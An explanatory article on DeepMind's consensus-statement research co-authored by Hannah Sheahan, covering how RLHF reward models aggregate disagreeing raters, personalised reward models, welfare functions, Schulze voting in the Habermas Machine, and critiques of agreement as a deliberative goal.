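# Hannah Sheahan's Consensus Research and Aligning AI with People Who Disagree

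## How a single reward signal treats disagreement

Hannah Sheahan co-authored two papers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on training language models to write statements that people with differing opinions will endorse. The work is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. More specifically, it belongs to what researchers now call pluralistic alignment, the design of systems for people whose values differ.

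Developers were adjusting language models to human preferences by asking people to judge the models' answers. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) objected that this treated everyone's preferences as those of one "generic" user whose tastes never change. They accept that assumption for a task like summarising an article, where the facts in the article settle what belongs in the summary. But it fails for a question such as whether Britain should re-nationalise its railways, on which reasonable and well-informed people disagree. So they asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on such questions, and trained a model to produce a short group statement that everyone in the group might endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker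 and colleagues (2024), presents a successor, the Habermas Machine, which also revises its statements after the group has criticised them.

Sheahan shares first authorship of the 2022 paper with Michiel Bakker and Martin Chadwick. According to its contribution statement, Sheahan helped design the experiments and the step that ranks candidate statements by predicted group welfare, build and run the training schemes, and collect the human data. Sheahan is fourth of twelve authors on the 2024 paper, in which Tessler and colleagues credit Sheahan with conceptualization and methodology. DeepMind's page for that paper lists Sheahan as an external author. In both papers, the authors make the arguments jointly.

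### From pairwise choices to a trained model

The practice that Bakker and colleagues objected to is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices, from many raters, and fit a reward model to them: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that people tend to prefer. The usual fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater picks X over Y depends only on the gap between their two scores:

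P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Two options with equal scores have even odds of being chosen, and a large gap makes the higher-scoring option nearly certain to be chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. This loss is the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) over every comparison, and it has no term for the person who made the choice.

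The developers then train the language model itself, which in this context they call the policy, to give answers with high reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model (technically, a KL divergence) stops the policy from drifting too far. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats alignment as a problem of collective choice, give the exact solution for an idealised policy that can take any form:

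new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the tilt strength. The larger it is, the harder the training pushes towards high-reward answers.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X and 40% prefer answer Y. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The same split, and so the same gap, could come from noise, if every rater thought X slightly better but judged carelessly and picked Y two times in five. It could also come from a real conflict of values, with 60% of raters firmly for X and 40% just as firmly for Y.

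If the policy starts with equal probability on the two answers, training at a tilt strength of 1 reproduces the raters' split. At 10, the odds on X rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and Y keeps roughly 1.7% of the probability. Even a starting model that gave Y nine times out of ten would end up giving it about 13.5% of the time. If the 40% who chose Y were careless, this is a good result, because X was the better answer. If they really preferred Y, two people in five now have an assistant that almost never gives the answer they would have chosen.

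How often raters' disagreements reflect real preferences is an empirical question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on language data that traces disagreement among raters to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values, as well as to error. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters answer without having any underlying preference, and that developers should find out where this happens before they worry about how to aggregate. One simple check is to ask the same person twice. Raters who choose randomly with 60/40 odds would contradict themselves on nearly half of the repeats, while convinced raters would not. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate each statement twice and excluded inconsistent raters from the data for their reward model.

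### Pooling raters is already a vote

When there are only two answers, a pooled reward favors the one most raters prefer. For three or more, Halpern and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which comparisons are unlimited and every answer can take whatever score fits best. Bradley-Terry training then ranks the answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The score is the basis of a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

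The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, raising or lowering one answer's reward brings no improvement. This requires the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, to equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Parts of this argument go back to work on tournament rankings in the 1920s. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF. The paper treats the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choices but never reaches the reward model.

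A pooled reward can favor a different answer than majority rule does. For example, three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two raters rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by three to two, so its Borda score is 0.6. Answer B loses to A but beats C on all five ballots, so its score is (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7. The pooled reward puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers.

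One argument for B is that no rater ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and a developer offering everyone the same assistant might well want that. The classic criticism is that this method favors blandness, because an answer everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that many people love and many others dislike.

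Other consequences of the rule are harder to defend. If C is removed from the example, A overtakes B, so the order of A and B depends on which other answers are compared. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and near-copies can shift the rewards of other answers, according to a proof reported in the survey. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, B's score drops to 0.4 and A wins.

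Some developers depart from Borda, perhaps without noticing, by reducing each comparison to its majority verdict before training, which discards the size of the split. The fitted reward then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. This is the Copeland rule, and it puts A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective of this kind contains an aggregation rule, a way of turning several people's preferences into one collective ranking.

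The Borda theorem assumes ideal conditions, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on a real reward model. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. They then measured how often the trained models scored a harmful reply above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half and 3.7% after training on the harmlessness half, though the second model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both halves gave 25.1%. The researchers also built a version that estimates a spread of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that spread. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy fell only from 68.2% to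 66.2%. The conflict here is between two labelling instructions, so it is only an analogy for disagreement between people. The same mechanism applies, though, because in both cases the reward model has no information about which standard lay behind a given choice.

### How strongly people feel

A pairwise choice shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. The developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Suppose the extra text costs 80% of users one unit of benefit each and gives the other 20% ten units each. Mentioning the grant would then benefit users by 1.2 units on average, even though 80% of them would vote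 against it.

Collecting more choices of the same kind does not fix this. The pooled ranking matches people's average preference when disagreement is just random error with the same distribution for every answer. Otherwise it may not, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn that a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

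Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into two camps with strong and opposite views, because both produce a 50/50 tally. A developer with only this data therefore cannot steer away from answers that one camp would hate. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second. A rule based on the product would choose the first answer, which has broad appeal, but the developer cannot apply that rule with single comparisons. The survey reports that two comparisons from each person are enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out the mix of preference types in a population, as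 long as the developer records that both came from the same person.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because one set of parameters has to score them all, including answers that no rater has seen. One uncontroversial requirement for an aggregation rule is that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should receive the higher reward. Bradley-Terry training guarantees this when each answer can be scored independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the guarantee can fail when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

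Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one rater. A version with numbers might place three answers on a plane, at a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The rater weighs the two features at 0.5 and 1, and so ranks the answers a, c, b. A linear reward is then fitted to the rater's comparisons, with weights of a fixed overall length. In two of the three comparisons, a differs from the other answer by about one unit on the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature reduces the loss most. The fitted weights are therefore close to (1, 0), which scores b at 0 and c at about −0.01, reversing the rater's preference for c over b. Because b and c are so close together, reversing them barely increases the loss. With several raters, the fixed length is unnecessary because their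 conflicting choices already penalise large weights along the disputed directions.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show that linear rewards respect unanimity in an idealised case, where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, which suggests that choosing training data carefully could help. Even in that case, the reward can contradict a majority.

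These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, counted them in data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. They repeatedly sampled 500 of these elections and fitted one linear Bradley-Terry reward to all 2,000 statements. The reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which a group was unanimous, and 22.71% of the other pairs on which a group had a majority. A fitting method designed to respect these preferences cut the figures to 0.44% and 1.72% using the same features, so the features alone cannot explain most of the errors. A linear score on top of a fixed text embedding is much cruder than the reward models that AI companies use, so the percentages may not transfer to those models. But a reward that reverses more than a fifth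 of the contested pairs is a poor guide to which statement a particular group would accept.

Even a perfect Borda ranking would leave that question unanswered, because it is a compromise among all the raters in the pool, but five people arguing about railways need a compromise that suits the five of them. Once a developer has merged the raters' choices into a single score, no later step can recover who made which choice. Bakker and colleagues therefore had to keep each person's preferences separate until someone deliberately combined them.

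## Predicting each person's agreement and combining the predictions

Bakker and colleagues kept preferences separate by dividing the work between two models. A writing model takes everyone's opinions and produces possible group statements. A personalised reward model then predicts how much each person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. Finally, a formula combines the predictions for the whole group to select the winning statement.

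In one of the paper's examples, four participants discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban, though two of them worried about smoke around children, and the fourth wanted to ban smoking everywhere. The system's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home, on the grounds that the home is a private space. On an agreement scale from 1 to 7, the opponents gave it 5, 7 and 7, and the supporter of a ban gave it 3. Without the prediction step, the same writing model proposed a ban in homes with children. This proposal got lower ratings, although it sounds more like a compromise. The opponents gave it 4, 6 and 4, and the supporter of a full ban gave it 2.

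### Writing statements and scoring them

The writing model is a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt describes a citizens' jury, lists the question and three to five opinions, and ends where the jury's consensus view should begin. The system samples 16 statements from this prompt, shuffling the opinions each time so that their order matters less.

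The personalised reward model takes the question, one opinion and one statement, and returns a single number. For five people and 16 statements, it makes 80 predictions. The opinion is its only information about a person, so it can make predictions for people who contributed nothing to its training. But two people who wrote the same opinion would get the same scores, however much they differed in other ways.

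Both models learned from participants' ratings. Participants separately rated how much they agreed with each statement and its quality, meaning how clear and well argued it was. The researchers trained the writer by fine-tuning Chinchilla on the statements that scored well for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage because they wanted the writer to keep producing a range of positions. A writer trained only on popular statements might offer much the same position 16 times, leaving few distinct positions for the reward model to rank.

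The researchers trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. They formed every possible pair from the six statements each participant rated, and discarded pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less. Training on these pairs worked much as in RLHF, except that the model's score for a statement also depends on the rater's opinion, so the model can learn that people with opposite opinions prefer opposite statements. The system had left one or two opinions out of some prompts without telling participants, so the data included people's reactions to statements that took no account of their views.

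The researchers ran this cycle twice, using the original Chinchilla to write the first batch of statements and the fine-tuned model to write the next. The second cycle improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1%, and they stopped there because data collection and training were expensive.

Bakker and colleagues used the scores only to rerank the 16 statements and return the best one, not to train the model that wrote them further by reinforcement learning. They cite earlier work in which reranking did as well as reinforcement learning or better. Reranking also let them change the rule for combining scores without retraining. The drawback is that the system can't return a statement better than the best of the 16.

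### One formula for the average, the product and the minimum

To turn several people's scores into one, the system uses a social welfare function, which is an aggregation rule for numerical scores. Bakker and colleagues took theirs from welfare economics, in which a whole family of such functions differs only in one parameter, α:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n people, all positive, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, which is the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 it is undefined as written, but its limit is the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Bakker and colleagues call this limiting case Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off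 person.

Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all rate another 5. The first statement has the higher average, 5.8 to 5. The second has the higher geometric mean, 5 to about 4.7, and the higher minimum, 5 to 1. The ranking switches at an α of about 0.8. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much enthusiasm from four people can make up for one person's strong objection.

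### What the 2022 experiments found

In the main evaluation, 530 people in groups of five discussed questions that the models had not seen in training, and another 267 people in groups of four discussed questions on topics absent from training. Participants first rated a blunt position statement, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". They then rated two statements from each of four systems: the full system using the average, the fine-tuned writer without reranking, and the original Chinchilla prompted with and without examples. A system won a comparison if the group's average agreement with its statements was higher, with ties excluded.

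The full system beat the prompted models in more than 70% of comparisons. In a separate experiment with 224 people, it won 79.9% of the time against Chinchilla prompted with examples and 82.0% against Chinchilla prompted without them. Its lead over the fine-tuned writer without reranking was much smaller, equivalent to a win rate of about 59% according to the paper. In a statistical model of the individual ratings, fine-tuning the writer raised the odds of a higher agreement rating on familiar topics by about 49% over prompting with examples, and reranking raised them by a further 13%. On new topics, the figures were 42% and 30%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training the writer on quality ratings, and the part of the system that represents individual disagreement added less.

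On about half of the familiar-topic rounds, the group was divided over the position statement. The full system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with on 40.8% of these rounds, compared with 33.8% for Chinchilla with no examples and no extra training. The 95% confidence intervals of the two figures overlap. Chinchilla probably did this well partly because a carefully worded paragraph is easier to accept than a bare "we should", whoever writes it.

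Another 375 people, in groups of four, compared the system's statements with the opinions of the other members of their group. Participants preferred their favorite statement from the system to their favorite human opinion 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on new ones. The people who wrote those opinions had not been asked to seek consensus, so the result does not show that the system outperforms a person who is trying to find agreement.

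A group statement can also differ little from one member's opinion. In a randomly chosen example about whether the government should subsidise house prices, the full system copied one participant's opinion word for word and added an opening sentence. The statement even kept a first-person remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle". Another member of the group had opposed subsidies altogether.

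Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system used the opinions it received or just wrote statements that any group would like. They built some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling participants whose were missing. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less than people whose opinions were included, by 0.47 points on the 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. The system was therefore tailoring its statements, at least to some extent, to the people whose opinions it had.

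But Bakker and colleagues caution that they do not know exactly why people preferred the full system. It also received more "excellent" ratings for quality, so better writing may explain part of its success. They add that people may treat good writing as a reason to agree, which could give confident or authoritative participants more influence over the result. Writing quality is unlikely to explain everything, because in the exclusion test, people left out agreed less with statements they considered about equally well written. The test does not measure how much of the full system's lead over the prompted models came from tailoring.

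### Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference

The choice of welfare function most clearly separates this method from training on pooled ratings, and Bakker and colleagues tested whether it mattered. They selected statements by the average, product or minimum of people's predicted agreement, asked groups to rate them, and calculated all three measures from the ratings. If the choice mattered, statements selected for their predicted minimum should have had the highest actual minimum, and likewise for the other two rules.

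None of the rules showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance, statements selected by the average had a higher minimum than statements selected by the minimum, which was the opposite of the expected result.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting statements by average agreement already achieves much of what the other rules are meant to achieve. In the main evaluation, agreement from the group's strongest dissenter was also higher for statements selected this way than for those from the other systems. If the same few statements score well under every rule, different rules will usually select the same statement.

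Errors in the predictions may also have played a part. The minimum depends on one person's score, so a single bad prediction can decide the outcome, while the average spreads errors over the group. The training loss also depends only on the gaps between one person's scores for different statements. Adding 2 to all of that person's scores would not change the loss or which statement has the highest average, but it could change who seems worst off, and so which statement has the highest minimum.

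Whatever the cause, the experiment provides no evidence that adjusting α changes how the system treats dissenters. The rules give different results when four people would score one statement 7 and the fifth would score it 1, while all five would score another statement 5. But this difference matters only if the system writes two statements like these and predicts their scores accurately.

### From scores to rankings

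All of these welfare functions assume that scores are comparable between people, so that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call it questionable and warn that it may reward people who exaggerate. Suppose four people score statement X at 5 and statement Y at 4, while a fifth person scores X at 4 and Y at 5. X wins on average, by 4.8 to 4.2. If the fifth person pretends to hate X and love Y, and so gets a score of 1 for X and 7 for Y, Y wins by 4.6 to 4.2. Participants in this system do not submit their own scores, so they would have to exaggerate in their written opinions.

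The Habermas Machine, the 2024 system, uses rankings instead. Its personalised reward model, which is smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters, still scores 16 statements for each person, but the system keeps only the order of the scores. The fifth person in the example then gains nothing by exaggerating, because they already ranked Y above X, and X still wins by four votes to one.

Rankings still leave people some incentive to misreport. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes get a better result by giving a false ranking. This is true of any non-random voting rule under which three or more options can win, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

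Rankings also introduce a problem that the 2022 method did not have. A statement's average score doesn't depend on which other statements are on the list, but in an election, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the writing model produces three nearly identical statements and a different one, B. Three of five voters prefer the similar statements, but each ranks a different one first, and all three rank B last. The other two voters rank B first. If the statement with the most first choices wins, B wins with two votes to one for each of the others, even though each of them would beat B by 3 to 2 in a direct contest. A system that holds elections among statements written by a language model needs some protection against this, since some of them may be paraphrases of each other.

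Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, a social choice function, which is a rule that picks a winner from rankings. The method satisfies independence of clones, meaning that adding or removing a near-copy of one candidate does not help or hurt the others. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997 and analyses it in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). Organisations including the Debian software project have adopted it for their votes.

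The Schulze method starts by comparing every pair of candidates by majority vote. If one candidate beats all the others, it wins. In the example, a copy of A wins if it also beats the other copies.

Sometimes no candidate statement beats all the others. Suppose four voters prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to A to B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. To break the cycle, the method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of voters on the winning side of its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has strength 6, while C's direct victory over A has strength 5, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B has strength 6, while the chain from B through C to A has strength 5, so A also ranks above B and wins. With three candidates, this is equivalent to ignoring the narrowest victory in the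 cycle.

The protection against clones covers only perfect clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines these as two candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, and observes that they are unlikely to occur in practice. If even one person ranks another statement between two paraphrases, perhaps because a single word in one of them puts that person off, the guarantee doesn't apply. This may not matter much, because a statement that beats every other one still wins, but paraphrases could affect the result when there is a cycle. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar limit for reward models. Developers can make training less sensitive to near-copies by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the protection then depends on how they define "close".

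The simulated election seems to have mattered more in the Habermas Machine than reranking did in the 2022 system. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that tests of versions without particular components showed the election was the part most responsible for statements that groups strongly endorsed.

### Problems that no aggregation rule can fix

The aggregation rule combines ballots that a model has predicted, so prediction errors can change the result. In a group of five, one wrong prediction can reverse a 3 to 2 majority. The predictions may also be less accurate for some people than for others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point to people from underrepresented groups, people who struggle to put their views into writing, and people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. They compare these people's position to that of voters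 with a confusing ballot paper.

The training data could add to this problem. Bakker and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants because their ratings were inconsistent. If some of those people found the task difficult, the reward model had fewer examples from people like them.

Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes, and asking people for more information when the model is uncertain. They also discuss aggregation methods that account for uncertainty in the predictions, but say these would not fully remove a bias in the reward model. Participants in the 2024 experiments ranked several of the machine's winning statements themselves, so their votes could correct some errors but could not bring back a statement that the simulated election had eliminated.

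The list of candidates can be unfair too. If none of the 16 statements about smoking mentions children, no voting rule can choose a compromise about children. According to the 2026 paper, the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidates representative, and only avoided exact duplicates. Tessler and colleagues would like the candidates as a whole to reflect the balance of opinion in the group, while individual statements try out different compromises. Measuring whether a list does this is hard, because a good compromise may rest on an idea that nobody in the group wrote down.

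Finally, the system cannot tell whether people mean what they write. Everyone's opinion goes to both the writing model and the reward model, so a participant who overstates a position can influence which statements appear on the ballot and the reward model's prediction of their own vote. Using rankings limits only the influence on the vote. Tessler and colleagues say that a fair debate requires participants prepared to contribute in good faith. The people in the 2022 study had little reason to act in bad faith, since nothing depended on the statements they were rating. People negotiating a contract or deciding a public policy would have much more to gain from misrepresenting their views.

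## Whether a group's agreement is a good target

Both DeepMind systems select the statement that they predict the group will endorse most. An AI system that serves a divided group in some other setting could aim for the same thing, provided that endorsement is worth aiming for. The 2024 paper never sets out the case for this as a single argument, but its experiments suggest one:

1. When the members of a group endorse a statement, they have found real common ground.
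2. The process that produces the statement treats the majority and the minority fairly.
3. The members agree because they have considered each other's views.
4. Predicted endorsement is therefore a sound target for an AI system that serves a divided group.

Tessler and colleagues collected evidence on each premise in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

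### What people endorsed

In a typical session, five people spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They had five minutes to write a private opinion on each question, averaging 65 words. The Habermas Machine turned the opinions into several group statements, which the participants rated and ranked. Each person then wrote a private critique of the winning statement, and the machine used the critiques to write revised versions. After voting on the revised versions, participants chose between the original winner and the new one. They never talked to each other. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

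Participants preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They might have favored it just because it came later, after they had put in more work. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, even after the researchers controlled for length, so what people wrote in their critiques made a difference.

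The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, they picked one member at random to mediate, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and neither side had a critique round. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length.

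Another 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. This may refer to a separate finding that the judges thought the human mediators' statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

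Whether this amounts to common ground depends on what the term means. Tessler and colleagues take it from linguistics, where it refers to what people accept for the purposes of conversation, whether or not they believe it. In their 2026 paper, they say that a statement of common ground could declare shared values or record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The 2024 paper uses this idea to answer readers who doubt that agreement is desirable. People may endorse a statement because they see it as the result of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", without sharing every view in it.

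That is a reasonable account of what a group statement could be, but it fits the measurements poorly. The endorsement question asked participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether it described the group's disagreement accurately. Participants could have given a high rating for either reason, and they could have given a low rating to a statement they thought fairly recorded views they rejected.

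The survey after each round suggests that participants also endorsed group statements because the statements expressed their own views well. On two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But on 60% of rounds, they said their view had not changed. So on at least a quarter of rounds, people kept their view and still thought the machine's statement expressed it better than they had. The better wording is useful, but it is not evidence that these participants had moved closer to anyone else.

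People in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, which may also have made them trust the statements more. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to Science, suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and that this trust may have rested on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly worries in *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, that people who assume a statement is neutral may examine it less critically.

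### Influence on the text and influence on people

To find out whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a language model that represents each text as a point in a 768-dimensional space. For each question, they drew a line from a text against the proposal to one in favor of it, and measured where every opinion and group statement fell along that line. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining the group statement's position.

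Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If everyone in the majority sits at +1 on the line and everyone in the minority at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 moves it to 0.28, a little closer to the middle. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revised statement includes concessions to the minority.

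The measure is fairly crude. Positions on the line account for about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance. They also measure only how far a text leans to one side, so a statement could move towards the minority by softening its wording without including any of the minority's reasons.

The participants themselves moved the other way, with ratings shifting towards the majority's position overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random changes of mind would tend to shrink majorities, which have more members to lose. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements also did not move further towards the majority, which they might have done if repetition were persuading them.

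A process can be fair to a minority's opinions and still leave the minority smaller. That is fine if its members changed their minds because they heard better arguments. But if they gave way because they learned the group's position from a polished text, the extra weight their opinions received in the revised statement does not make up for this. The experiments do not show which happened.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers' idea of fairness is too narrow. They take people's preferences as given and try to satisfy as many of them as possible, whereas deliberation is supposed to give people room to ask what their preferences should be. Palomo Hernández also objects to the way the questions were chosen. A language model generated them from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive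 comments. One of the examples asked about raising corporate taxes "further", which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine, since a group could bring its own questions. The objection about preferences is harder to answer, because training rewards the system for predicting what people will accept, not for getting them to reconsider.

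### Why groups became less divided

Some participants did reconsider their views. Before and after each session, they rated their agreement with a blunt position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues calculated a group's agreement score as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores 0.

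The score rose by about eight points on average across the three main cohorts. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

This could have happened just because people learned what the others thought. So the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statements, and their score did not change. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that exposure to other people's views was not enough. It also counts against the idea that dissenters gave way once they knew they were outnumbered, because these participants could also see when they were outnumbered.

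However, the two procedures differed in more than the group statement. People who only read opinions did not write critiques, and writing a critique may itself make someone reconsider. The experiment with human mediators had no critique round either, yet in an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that groups converged to a similar extent on rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. So the convergence may come from a good group statement, whoever writes it. This also weakens Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine changed people's minds by imposing an agreement that an algorithm had predicted they would accept.

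The researchers repeated the procedure with a more representative sample. Working with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, they selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three weekly sessions in the spring of 2023, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. Group agreement rose again, and people endorsed the statements about as strongly as before.

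All the groups in this assembly discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups shifted in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, so the shifts did not all favor one side of politics. Views on Brexit did not change.

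One worrying explanation would be that the language model was biased towards certain answers and shifted every group's views towards them. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction its members moved. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so a modest effect remains possible.

None of this shows what participants were thinking. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the results "underdetermined". The participants may have worked through their differences, or the machine may have produced wording that everyone could accept. Rankings of statements would look the same in both cases.

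Flechtner proposes testing for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations on an issue bear on the choice between policies. People can have this and still want different policies. Political scientists measure it with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a few policies, before and after they deliberate. For each pair of people, the index compares the correlation between their ratings of the considerations (c) with the correlation between their policy rankings (p):

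DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

Suppose two people disagree about the considerations, with a correlation of −0.5, and disagree about the policies to the same degree. Their score is 1, the maximum, because their reasons account for their disagreement. Two other people rank the policies identically, a correlation of 1, but their views on the considerations have a correlation of only 0.1. Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. A measure of agreement would give the second pair a much higher score than the first.

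Tessler and colleagues did not collect this kind of data, so Flechtner's objection stands. Flechtner also cites evidence that language models struggle to rank policies consistently with the considerations they endorse. This evidence matters less here because it comes from off-the-shelf models, while the Habermas Machine's personalised reward model was trained on thousands of real rankings.

### Agreement as the purpose of deliberation

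Other critics object to the target itself. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, according to the 2024 paper, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández calls this a misreading, arguing that Habermas does not make agreement the goal, describes consensus as "unattainable", and holds that any outcome must remain open to challenge. On this account, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement, since someone who only wants to impose a position is not really deliberating. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, reports that Habermas also objected, saying that the researchers had misunderstood the theory and that the name seemed to serve promotional purposes.

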